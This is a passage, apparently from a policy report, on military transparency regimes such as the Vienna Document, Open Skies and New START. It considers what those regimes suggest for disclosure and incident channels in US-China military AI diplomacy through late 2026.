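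The Vienna Document also lets a state that is worried about another's unusual military activity demand an explanation within 48 hours. Ukraine did so on 11 February 2022, when Russian troops were massing near its borders. Russia gave no explanation, stayed away from the meeting that Ukraine then called, and invaded on 24 February. American intelligence and commercial satellites had already revealed the build-up in detail, so the procedure added little to what was known about Russian capabilities. But the refusal was some evidence of Russia's intentions, because a state that was really holding an exercise would have lost almost nothing by explaining it.

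In 2023, 51 of the 57 OSCE states still exchanged information on their forces under the Vienna Document, according to Wezeman and Wezeman. Russia was the most important absentee, which left an exchange mostly among countries that didn't fear one another.

### Open Skies

The Open Skies Treaty, signed in 1992 and in force from 2002, let its members photograph one another's territory from unarmed aircraft. The country being photographed got 72 hours' notice and could put its own officials on board. The treaty limited the cameras to a resolution of about 30 centimetres, enough to tell a tank from a truck, and any member could buy copies of the pictures. Its 34 members had made more than 1,500 flights by 2020.

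The United States learned relatively little from Open Skies flights because its satellites took better pictures. Smaller countries without satellites gained more, and all treaty members could discuss the photographs openly because they weren't secret. Governments also used flights to send political messages. In December 2018, shortly after Russia seized three Ukrainian naval vessels, the United States and several allies flew over Ukraine to show support.

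Members of the Open Skies Treaty disagreed about access long before the treaty lost its two largest participants. Russia restricted the length of flights over Kaliningrad, its heavily armed territory between Poland and Lithuania, and in 2019 it refused to allow a flight over a major exercise. The United States left in November 2020 and Russia left in December 2021, about two months before it invaded Ukraine. The remaining members can still fly over one another's territory, but most of them are allies or friends.

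### New START

New START took effect in February 2011 and allowed the United States and Russia 1,550 deployed nuclear warheads each, on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers. To show that it was keeping to these limits, each country had to:

- exchange full figures on its missiles, bombers and warheads every six months
- give each missile and bomber its own identification number
- notify the other when it moved one of them or changed its status
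- accept up to 18 inspections a year, ten of them at bases with deployed weapons

By February 2023 the two countries had exchanged more than 25,000 notifications, or nearly six a day, and had carried out 328 inspections.

At a missile base, the hosts told the inspectors how many warheads each missile carried. The inspectors then picked a missile, and the hosts opened it with the warheads covered, so that the inspectors could count them without seeing their design. If the hosts had understated the number on one missile in ten, inspectors checking one random missile on each of ten visits a year would have had a 65 per cent chance of finding at least one false figure in a year, and an 88 per cent chance over two years. One extra warhead on each of a tenth of Russia's roughly 500 deployed missiles would have gained it only about 50 warheads, or 3 per cent of the limit, so cheating on a useful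 scale would have required more false figures and been very risky.

Satellites could already count missile silos in the 1960s, but they can't see how many warheads are inside a missile. The treaty therefore gave intelligence services a count they badly wanted and couldn't easily get themselves. The US government's 2020 compliance review found that both countries were fully complying, as the Federation of American Scientists noted.

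Inspections stopped in early 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia refused to readmit inspectors in August 2022, and Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty in February 2023. Russia promised to stay within the treaty's limits but stopped sharing data, and the United States then stopped too. Putin complained that the United States wanted to inspect Russian nuclear bases while helping Ukraine attack them. His complaint again reflected the trade-off between transparency and security, although the bases' locations were already known. In June 2025 Ukrainian drones struck several of the bases, reportedly damaging about a third of Russia's nuclear-capable bombers.

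### What New START did for planners

In 2010 General Kevin Chilton, the head of US Strategic Command, told senators that without the New START treaty the United States would have neither limits on Russian forces nor insight into them. This was a forecast from an interested party, since Chilton wanted the Senate to approve the treaty. His view still matters because he was responsible for American nuclear war plans, and he valued the information as well as the limits.

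The size of the remaining disagreements is better evidence. In 1960 American analysts projected at least five times as many Soviet missiles as existed. Under New START, Russia's last declaration, in September 2022, gave 1,549 deployed warheads, according to the Arms Control Association's *Arms Control and Proliferation Profile*. In its review of Russian compliance for 2024, the US government said Russia might have exceeded the treaty's limit of 1,550 for part of the year, but probably not by much. Defence Blog's *Russia violates nuclear pact terms* reports that the lack of inspections made it impossible to be sure. In the arms race equations, this is an uncertainty of a few per cent in *w*, the factor by which a state overestimates its rival.

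Much of this was due to satellites, but the treaty had also given analysts an accurate starting point. Missile forces change slowly enough that the last declaration stayed useful for years, and analysts could update it by watching for new missiles and submarines.

Losing the shared counting rules also made figures harder to compare. The treaty counted each bomber as one warhead, however many it could carry, and Russia declared 1,549 deployed warheads under that rule. The Arms Control Association cites an outside estimate of about 1,720 for early 2025, which did not use the rule. A reader who missed this could easily mistake the 11 per cent difference for a build-up.

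The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Putin had offered in September 2025 to observe its limits for another year if the United States did the same, but the two countries had not agreed on a successor when SIPRI published its yearbook in June. SIPRI's director said that the lack of a successor, combined with new weapons programmes, could further weaken confidence in efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, according to Gujarat Samachar's *Global nuclear arsenal modernisation accelerates as arms control weakens*.

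SIPRI estimated that in January 2026, just before New START expired, the United States had 1,770 deployed warheads and Russia had 1,796. It is too early to tell whether either country will build more because it can no longer check on the other. The cause of any buildup will also be hard to identify, because China's arsenal has grown to as many as 620 warheads and American planners worry about facing both rivals at once. China was never a party to New START, so even a perfect exchange of information between Washington and Moscow would not have settled that worry.

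### Does openness cause good relations?

States that exchange military information tend to get along better than states that don't, but that may be because friendly states are more willing to exchange it. A simple example shows how misleading the comparison can be. Imagine 100 pairs of friendly states, each with a 5 per cent chance of a crisis in a given year, and 100 hostile pairs, each with a 25 per cent chance. Suppose 70 of the friendly pairs and 20 of the hostile ones exchange reports, and the reports have no effect at all. The pairs that exchange them would still have crises less than half as often:

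| | Friendly pairs | Hostile pairs | Average chance of a crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Exchange reports** | 70 | 20 | 9% |
| **Do not exchange reports** | 30 | 80 | 20% |

The political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in 1996 that states usually keep their treaties because they mostly sign ones that require little more than they would have done anyway. High compliance is therefore poor evidence that a treaty changed anything. Much of the European record fits this argument, since the measures expanded when Gorbachev wanted better relations and shrank when Putin did not. It also fits Vaynman's argument that states choose self-reporting when they have already been cooperating.

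In *Promoting Peace with Information* (2007), Dan Lindley examined how information affected disputes among the European great powers after 1815 and in UN peacekeeping missions in Cyprus, the Golan Heights, Namibia and Cambodia. He found that information could calm fears, but the effect depended on what the two sides already knew. UN missions helped in Namibia and Cambodia by countering rumours among people who had few other reliable sources. UN inspections on the Golan Heights added less because Israel and Syria already watched each other closely. Among the great powers, greater clarity sometimes helped a government make its threats more convincing, which may also prevent a war but does little to reassure the other side.

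Virginia Page Fortna's "Scraps of Paper?" (2003) used statistics to examine how long peace lasted after wars between states. Stronger ceasefire agreements went with longer peace, even after she allowed for conditions that make peace easier or harder to keep, such as how decisively one side had won. Demilitarised zones, peacekeepers and joint commissions for handling disputes were among the measures that helped. This is reasonable evidence that agreements do more than reflect existing goodwill. But she studied ceasefires rather than peacetime arms competition, and the measures that helped did more than pass on information.

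India and Pakistan have never been on good terms for long, but they have exchanged lists of their nuclear facilities every January since 1992. They do this under an agreement signed in 1988, in which they promise not to attack each other's facilities. The exchanges have continued through several armed clashes, so hostile states can sustain disclosure if it is narrow and serves both of them. The lists have not stopped either country from building more nuclear weapons, which the agreement does not prohibit.

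No study has isolated whether disclosure leads a rival to buy fewer weapons, which is the most important question here. Doing so would require records of what planners would have ordered without the information, which governments seldom release. Marie-France Desjardins had good reason to warn in 1996 against overselling confidence-building measures.

### What military AI has in common with these systems

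New START dealt with large objects that both countries could count in the same way. Apart from data centres and advanced chips, military AI offers few of these. The other features that went with success are just as unevenly present:

| Feature | Evidence from earlier systems | Military AI |
|---|---|---|
| Information the rival needs and can't easily get | Warheads inside missiles under New START; much less from Open Skies for the United States | Yes, especially how software performs and who may authorise its use |
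| Independent ways to check it | Satellites and inspectors for missiles; none for the biological reports | Good for large buildings, poor for software |
| Slow change | Missile data stayed useful for years | Slow for data centres, very fast for models |
| A limit or rule to compare it with | 1,550 warheads; no limit on spending at the UN | No agreed limit on numbers or spending |
| Officials who read it and ask questions | New START had a joint commission; few officials read the biological reports | Governments would have to create this, but could do so quickly |
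| All the main rivals take part | China was outside New START; the largest spenders skip the UN reports | Possible between two countries, harder with private companies and other powers |

How quickly AI changes is probably the worst of these problems. A count of Russian warheads was still a fair guide two years later, but a two-year-old description of a military AI system might mislead more than it informed. The reporting forms would also have to change quickly. The forms for the biological reports have had no major revision since 1991, although biology has changed enormously.

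States would be tempted to stay just below any threshold, as Russia and Belarus apparently did with their 12,700 troops. If states had to report AI projects above a certain budget, a ministry could divide a large project into several small ones. Inspectors would struggle to prove that separate software contracts were really one project, which is harder than estimating the size of an army in a field.

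The UN advisory board identified a more basic difficulty, which is that states would have to decide whether their measures should cover accidents, deliberate threats or both, who would have to follow them, and what outcomes to prevent. Many governments would also need help. Nearly half of the officials polled about the biological reports said they needed guidance to complete them, and those reports mostly cover laboratories and outbreaks. Questions about how a targeting system performs in unfamiliar conditions would be much harder to answer, even for the country that owns the system.

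## Disclosure measures proposed and agreed for military AI

Researchers have proposed several ways for states to disclose information about their military AI, most of them based on Cold War agreements. Governments have agreed to much less. Between 2023 and November 2026, many endorsed general principles, and the United States and China promised to talk and to warn each other about accidents, but none promised to reveal a budget or a weapon's performance.

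Brookings separates measures that make a crisis over military AI less likely from measures that limit the harm once one has begun. A hotline mostly limits harm. It might stop a war even if both countries buy just as many drones the following year, so a measure can be worth having without reducing arms competition.

### Publishing rules and test procedures

In the 2021 CNAS paper, Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre suggested that armed forces publicly describe how they test AI. A state could list the trials a targeting program must pass, and who signs off on each one, without releasing the program or its scores. The United States has had a public directive on autonomous weapons since 2012, and Britain published its rules for "dependable" military AI in November 2024.

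Such rules mainly reveal goals, but a rival can also use them to estimate when a system could be deployed. If a navy requires a year of sea trials for any software that steers a boat, a program that left the laboratory in March should not be on patrol in June. A rival planner who believes this can rule out a June deployment, which makes the worst case less severe. Publishing the rules does the navy little harm because they describe procedures rather than code.

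The rules are hard to check, however, because outsiders can't watch officers apply them. Most rules also have exceptions. The American directive lets the deputy secretary of defense waive the senior review of a weapon when the military need is urgent. A Chinese analyst who fully trusted the directive would still have to allow for a hurried deployment in a crisis, which is probably what worries Beijing most.

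### Briefings between officers

Horowitz and Scharre also suggested direct talks between armed forces. CNAS (2026) returned to the idea shortly before that year's summit in Beijing. It called military AI the most tractable subject the two countries could discuss, because both want to avoid unintended escalation. It thought talks could at best keep AI from setting off a crisis and help leaders stop a crisis from turning into war.

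Briefings can cover investments, capabilities and goals, and they allow questions. Suppose an American officer states that no drone fires without a person's approval. A Chinese officer could ask whether the drone flies home, circles or carries on when it loses its radio link. The answer would reveal more than the original statement, but it would also help anyone planning to cut the link, so the Americans would have to decide beforehand how much to tell. The Chinese couldn't confirm the answer in the meeting, but they could compare it with their own intelligence and with how American drones behave in exercises.

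The side that discloses first may also receive nothing in return, as the Obama administration found when it briefed Chinese officers on cyber doctrine in 2014. Trading answers to one question at a time would limit how much that side reveals before the other reciprocates.

### Marking autonomous vehicles and agreeing how they behave

Horowitz and Scharre suggested marking autonomous systems so that a captain who met an uncrewed boat would know whether a person was steering it remotely. Ships already use lights to signal their condition to other crews. For example, two red lights, one above the other, warn that a vessel can't manoeuvre properly.

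A mark of this kind reveals one fact about one vehicle. It has few drawbacks in peacetime, but in a war it would show an enemy which boats to try to fool, so navies would probably remove the marks once fighting began. Anyone can see a lamp, but it doesn't prove what the software is doing. A navy might even mark remotely piloted boats as autonomous to have an excuse for reckless manoeuvres.

Rules about behaviour are easier to check. In the 1960s American and Soviet warships often harassed one another, and some collided. In the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, the two navies promised to keep clear of each other's formations and not to simulate attacks by aiming guns or missiles at passing ships. Their officers also met regularly to go over complaints. The agreement did not limit how many ships either navy could build. Serious incidents became less common afterwards, partly because any captain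 could see whether the other ship was obeying the agreement.

Horowitz and Scharre proposed a similar agreement for autonomous systems. Two countries might promise, for instance, that their autonomous boats will stay 500 metres from crewed ships and turn away if another vessel approaches. Crews could check this by watching. But because the boats would be predictable, a fishing fleet could drive them out of disputed waters by sailing straight at them. Programmers would also have to settle in advance what a human captain decides on the spot. Such an agreement would make collisions less likely, but a rival would learn nothing from it about how many boats the other navy had or how they would behave in a war.

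### Reporting incidents

During the Cuban Missile Crisis, American officials needed about 12 hours to receive and decode one long message from Khrushchev. In June 1963 the American and Soviet governments agreed to set up a direct teletype link, the original "hotline". They used it during the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967. After Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, President Lyndon Johnson told Moscow that the American aircraft heading towards the ship were only going to investigate. His message disclosed the purpose of the flight, which Soviet forces could not tell from seeing the aircraft.

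A 1971 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union is a closer model for AI. Each country promised to tell the other immediately about any accident that might set off a nuclear weapon, and to give notice of launches that would send missiles beyond its own territory in the other's direction. A state could similarly report that a software fault had sent its drones across a border.

An example with invented figures suggests that an incident channel would work much better if the owner could also switch its machines off in plain view. Suppose a navy sees ten autonomous boats turn towards its ships and thinks there is a 20 per cent chance of a deliberate attack. The boats' owner calls to say that they have malfunctioned. Perhaps 90 per cent of owners with a real malfunction would call, but so would 60 per cent of attackers, because a false call is easy to make. The call therefore lowers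 the chance of an attack only to about 14 per cent. Now suppose the boats also stop within a minute, and that 80 per cent of honest owners but only 4 per cent of attackers would both call and stop them. The chance of an attack then falls to about 1 per cent.

Reporting an accident reveals a weakness to rivals, who may work out what caused the failure. States would therefore be inclined to report only the accidents that others had already noticed, so the reports would be a poor guide to how reliable their systems were. The reports would also do little to correct an overestimate of a rival's forces. An analyst who thought a rival had between 200 and 2,000 drones would have little reason to change that estimate after hearing that one had crashed.

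### Declaring spending

Spending declarations would do more to correct overestimates than most of these measures, but they get much less attention. This is probably because researchers based their proposals mainly on agreements meant to prevent accidental war, which had little to do with budgets.

A spending total would show a rival the rough scale of the effort, and a breakdown would also show its direction. A state could disclose totals from past years with little harm to itself. Outsiders could check an American declaration more easily than a Chinese one.

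### What companies could disclose

Private companies build many of the models that armed forces use, so governments don't hold all the relevant information themselves. In January 2023 OpenAI and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab, at the University of California, held a workshop on this problem with people from AI companies, government and universities. Sarah Shoker, Andrew Reddie and colleagues described the results in *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (2023). They discussed six measures:

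- hotlines for use in a crisis
- sharing reports of incidents
- system cards, which are documents describing a model's tested abilities and weaknesses
- labels or hidden marks that show where a piece of content came from
- joint exercises, including red teaming, in which people attack a system to find its flaws
- sharing data sets and tests

The list does not include spending. Of its six measures, system cards are probably the most useful for estimating capabilities, because a rival can often check them. If an American company publishes a model's test results, Chinese researchers who can use the model can run similar tests themselves. They can't do this with a version that the Pentagon has trained further on secret data, so the card gives them only a rough starting point for judging the military system. By publishing the card, the company gives up some commercial secrecy and might show an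 adversary where the model is weak.

In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced that its members had agreed to share information on vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. The agreement doesn't include Chinese companies or armed forces, but it shows that close competitors can agree to exchange limited kinds of information.

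An incident channel between governments would also depend on companies, because their engineers may notice a fault days before any official does and would have to report it before the government could warn anyone. Gilad Abiri argues in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) that the United States and China should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. If both countries imposed the same duties, their warnings would be easier to compare, though their armed forces might well exempt themselves.

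### Principles, resolutions and summits

The United States launched its Political Declaration on responsible military AI in February 2023 and issued a revised text that November, which dropped a commitment to human control over nuclear weapons decisions. The declaration covers legal reviews, testing, training and the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. Endorsing states also undertake to release "appropriate information" about how they carry it out, but each state decides what is appropriate. China and Russia, the countries that most worry American planners, have not endorsed the declaration.

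The UN General Assembly adopted its first general resolution on military AI in December 2024, by 159 votes to 2, with Russia and North Korea against. The resolution affirmed that international law applies to military AI and asked the secretary-general to collect governments' views. A follow-up in 2025 called for informal exchanges in Geneva in 2026. Governments can describe their policies in their submissions and at these exchanges, but the resolutions don't ask them to disclose programmes or budgets. Another 2025 resolution dealt with the risks of AI in nuclear command systems, and most nuclear-armed states did not support it.

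A separate series of summits has lost support from the leading powers. In The Hague in February 2023, both the United States and China endorsed a short call for responsible use of military AI. In Seoul in September 2024, about 60 states, including the United States, endorsed a longer "Blueprint for Action", but China did not. In A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of 85 participating countries signed the final text, and the United States and China both declined.

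The A Coruña text encouraged states to share information about how they oversee military AI "where consistent with national security". This clause probably didn't drive many countries away, since it lets a government withhold whatever it wants. Delegates told Reuters that strained relations between the United States and its European allies had made some countries reluctant to sign. Most of the countries that did sign don't arm against each other.

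### Geneva and Lima, 2024

American and Chinese officials held their first intergovernmental talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the talks produced no joint statement or specific project. The American side raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese side objected to American limits on chip exports.

The two governments also sent different kinds of officials. The White House National Security Council and the State Department led the American team, which included AI safety specialists, while a regional department of the foreign ministry led the Chinese team. Geopolitechs infers that Washington saw the talks as a way to manage technical risks, while Beijing saw them more as a way to steady relations between the two countries. If so, a detailed American question about testing would have gone to people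 whose main job was diplomacy.

In Lima that November, Biden and Xi made a one-sentence statement on nuclear weapons that disclosed more. The United States had already published a similar policy in 2022, so the statement was news mainly because China had joined it. The American policy is also broader. It keeps a human involved in actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision, whereas the Lima statement covers only the decision to use the weapons. A president who launched missiles because an AI system had given a false warning of attack would have kept to the Lima statement. Neither country offered a way to check compliance.

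### Beijing, May 2026

After Lima, the two governments held no official AI talks for well over a year. Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026 restarted them. On 19 May, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman announced that the leaders had agreed to launch a government dialogue on AI, but the White House had made no formal announcement by then. Trump told Fox News that he and Xi had discussed guardrails, which he said were hard to agree on "when we are competing with each other".

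Bessent was more definite. In a CNBC interview, he described a protocol on best practices that would keep AI models away from "non-state actors", such as criminals and terrorists. This is a sensible aim for two rivals because neither has to reveal anything about its own forces, but for the same reason it does little to help either judge what the other's forces can do.

The choice of negotiators also suggested that the talks would not focus on military matters. Fudan University in Shanghai, citing Reuters, noted that the two countries' trade teams were now coordinating the AI talks. It considered this practical because the teams met often, but expected the talks to focus more on export controls and rules for models. Trade officials are unlikely to know how a navy tests its drones and may lack the authority to find out.

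### New York and Washington, September 2026

By early September the US and China were preparing for the first official talks of Trump's second term devoted exclusively to AI, according to Chen's *Exclusive-US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* (2026). Bessent and the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, met in New York later that month. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the AI discussions as part of consultations on trade and the economy, and called them candid and constructive. The American side proposed a way for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security.

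Xi then visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. Both governments announced an AI dialogue and a communication channel for incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two texts, which are nearly identical. The White House called the subject "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, while the Chinese text used "AI". The White House expected the next exchange "by November 2026", and Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported that it would take place in November.

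In its own summary of the leaders' meeting, China added that AI must stay under human control and that the two countries could jointly prevent its misuse. Neither government published a threshold for reporting an incident, and the texts don't make clear whether the channel covers military systems, civilian models or both. A government could reasonably argue that a drone straying over a border was a military matter outside the agreement.

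CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that the leaders also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, though the summit produced no major breakthrough. After an accident with an armed drone, a line between commanders might be more useful than one between treasury officials.

### Shenzhen, November 2026

On 10 November, a week before travelling to China, Bessent described his plans for the dialogue. He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Exchanging testing methods would be the first real disclosure in this series of agreements, but it would concern models before release, and Bessent did not extend it to weapons.

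Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and over the next two days the American side described their agreement on AI in three ways. Trump first said that he and Xi thought guardrails were good, as The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reported. Back at the White House, he said that they had agreed to draw up AI safety rules together, according to Sputnik's *特朗普表示与习近平主席就制定人工智能领域的共同安全措施达成一致* (2026). Bessent was the most specific, saying that they had pledged to keep humans involved in military decisions.

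Even Bessent's account contains two different pledges. In the CNBC interview quoted by AsiaOne, he first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", then that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The first pledge is broader and would presumably rule out a drone that picks its own targets, whereas the second would allow thousands of such drones as long as a general had ordered the operation. Since the Chinese account of the meeting mentions only human control of AI in general, outsiders can't tell which pledge Xi accepted, if he accepted either. More than a week after the meeting, Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

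On the same day, Trump, Xi and Putin issued a joint declaration that promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The declaration set no date, and Putin said nobody would be forced to comply with it. China has long rejected three-way talks on cutting nuclear weapons, arguing that its arsenal is much smaller than the American and Russian ones.

### Did the promised exchange take place?

Neither government appears to have announced a separate round of the AI dialogue by early December. On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that the talks were still to come, and that no public statement explained who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert. A week later, five days after the leaders met, Caixin still described the next dialogue as scheduled for November. Caixin's report is weak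 evidence, because it may have repeated the September announcement.

There is no public sign that the exchange of testing methods Bessent had described took place, though officials could have met privately. The two governments may count the Shenzhen meeting itself as the exchange, although a conversation between two presidents is not what Bessent had described. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) had referred beforehand to a "new Shenzhen dialogue", and Bessent had said the leaders' meeting would advance the talks.

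### What each agreement discloses

Sorting the agreements by what they reveal makes the gap between them and the researchers' proposals fairly plain:

| Agreement or text | Investments | Capabilities | Goals | Opens a line of communication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political Declaration, 2023 | No | No | Yes, as general principles | Yes, among endorsing states |
| UN resolution, December 2024 | No | No | Only what states volunteer | Yes, through the UN |
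| Geneva talks, May 2024 | No | None made public | Views on risk, in private | Yes, but no second round followed for two years |
| Lima statement, November 2024 | No | No | Yes, one limit on nuclear use | No |
| A Coruña text, February 2026 | No | No | Some, about oversight; the US and China did not sign | Yes, among signatories |
| US-China AI dialogue, September 2026 | No | Possibly, through testing methods | Views on risks and benefits | Yes |
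| Incident channel, September 2026 | No | Possibly, after a failure | Possibly, during an incident | Yes, once someone staffs it |
| Shenzhen understanding, November 2026 | No | No | Yes, by the American account | No |

None of these texts discloses investments. Their disclosures about goals are short, and nobody can check them. In January 2023, an American planner who sized forces to the worst plausible estimate of China would have found little in them to justify a lower estimate.

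### Confidence building or arms control

Lonergan thinks the US-Chinese steps should be judged as confidence-building measures, not as arms control. The dialogue and the incident channel don't restrain either country's work on AI or change the balance of power, and they include no way to verify or enforce anything. As a confidence-building measure, a channel that stopped one drone accident from being misread would be a success even if both countries kept buying drones as fast as before.

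This is a fair way to judge the agreements, and it removes one common complaint about them. It also implies that they were never likely to slow an arms build-up. In the arms race equations, a hotline barely changes *w*, a state's overestimate of its rival. It may still help indirectly if officials who get used to exchanging warnings later agree to exchange figures.

Chinese opinion on whether distrust has to ease before confidence-building measures can begin seems to have moved a little. Xiao (2025) wrote that any such measures on AI between China and the United States would require efforts to move beyond the security dilemma. That comes close to making the measures depend on the result they are meant to produce. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) argues, more practically, that cooperation should go on alongside competition.

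Some doubt that the two governments can turn their promises into working arrangements. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that both need agencies able to evaluate models, set thresholds and authorise a response. Without such agencies, it argues, the leaders' endorsement produces "a channel rather than a process". An alert about a dangerous model would reach an official who couldn't judge how serious it was and had no authority to respond.

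The record of US-Chinese military contacts strengthens the objection. China suspended several military dialogues in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the US defense secretary. Beijing has often treated military talks as a favour it can withdraw to show displeasure, so it might stop using a channel for AI incidents during the kind of crisis the channel was meant for. Some Chinese critics also object that safety rules for close encounters encourage American forces to keep operating near China's coast, much as a seat belt might encourage a reckless driver.

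A sceptic could add that the promises may do some harm, because leaders who have announced a channel can claim to have dealt with the problem and may feel less pressure to disclose anything. Trump returned from Shenzhen describing an unpublished agreement on safety rules, days after his Commerce Department moved to tighten China's access to advanced chips. Chinese planners deciding how much military AI to buy would probably give more weight to the chip restrictions than to the agreement.

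The 1963 hotline is the best evidence against this pessimism. It began as a simple teletype link between two governments that had little trust in each other, and it was useful in 1967 because trained operators had kept it running. The American and Chinese governments have not yet said publicly who will do that job for AI. Their presidents are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.
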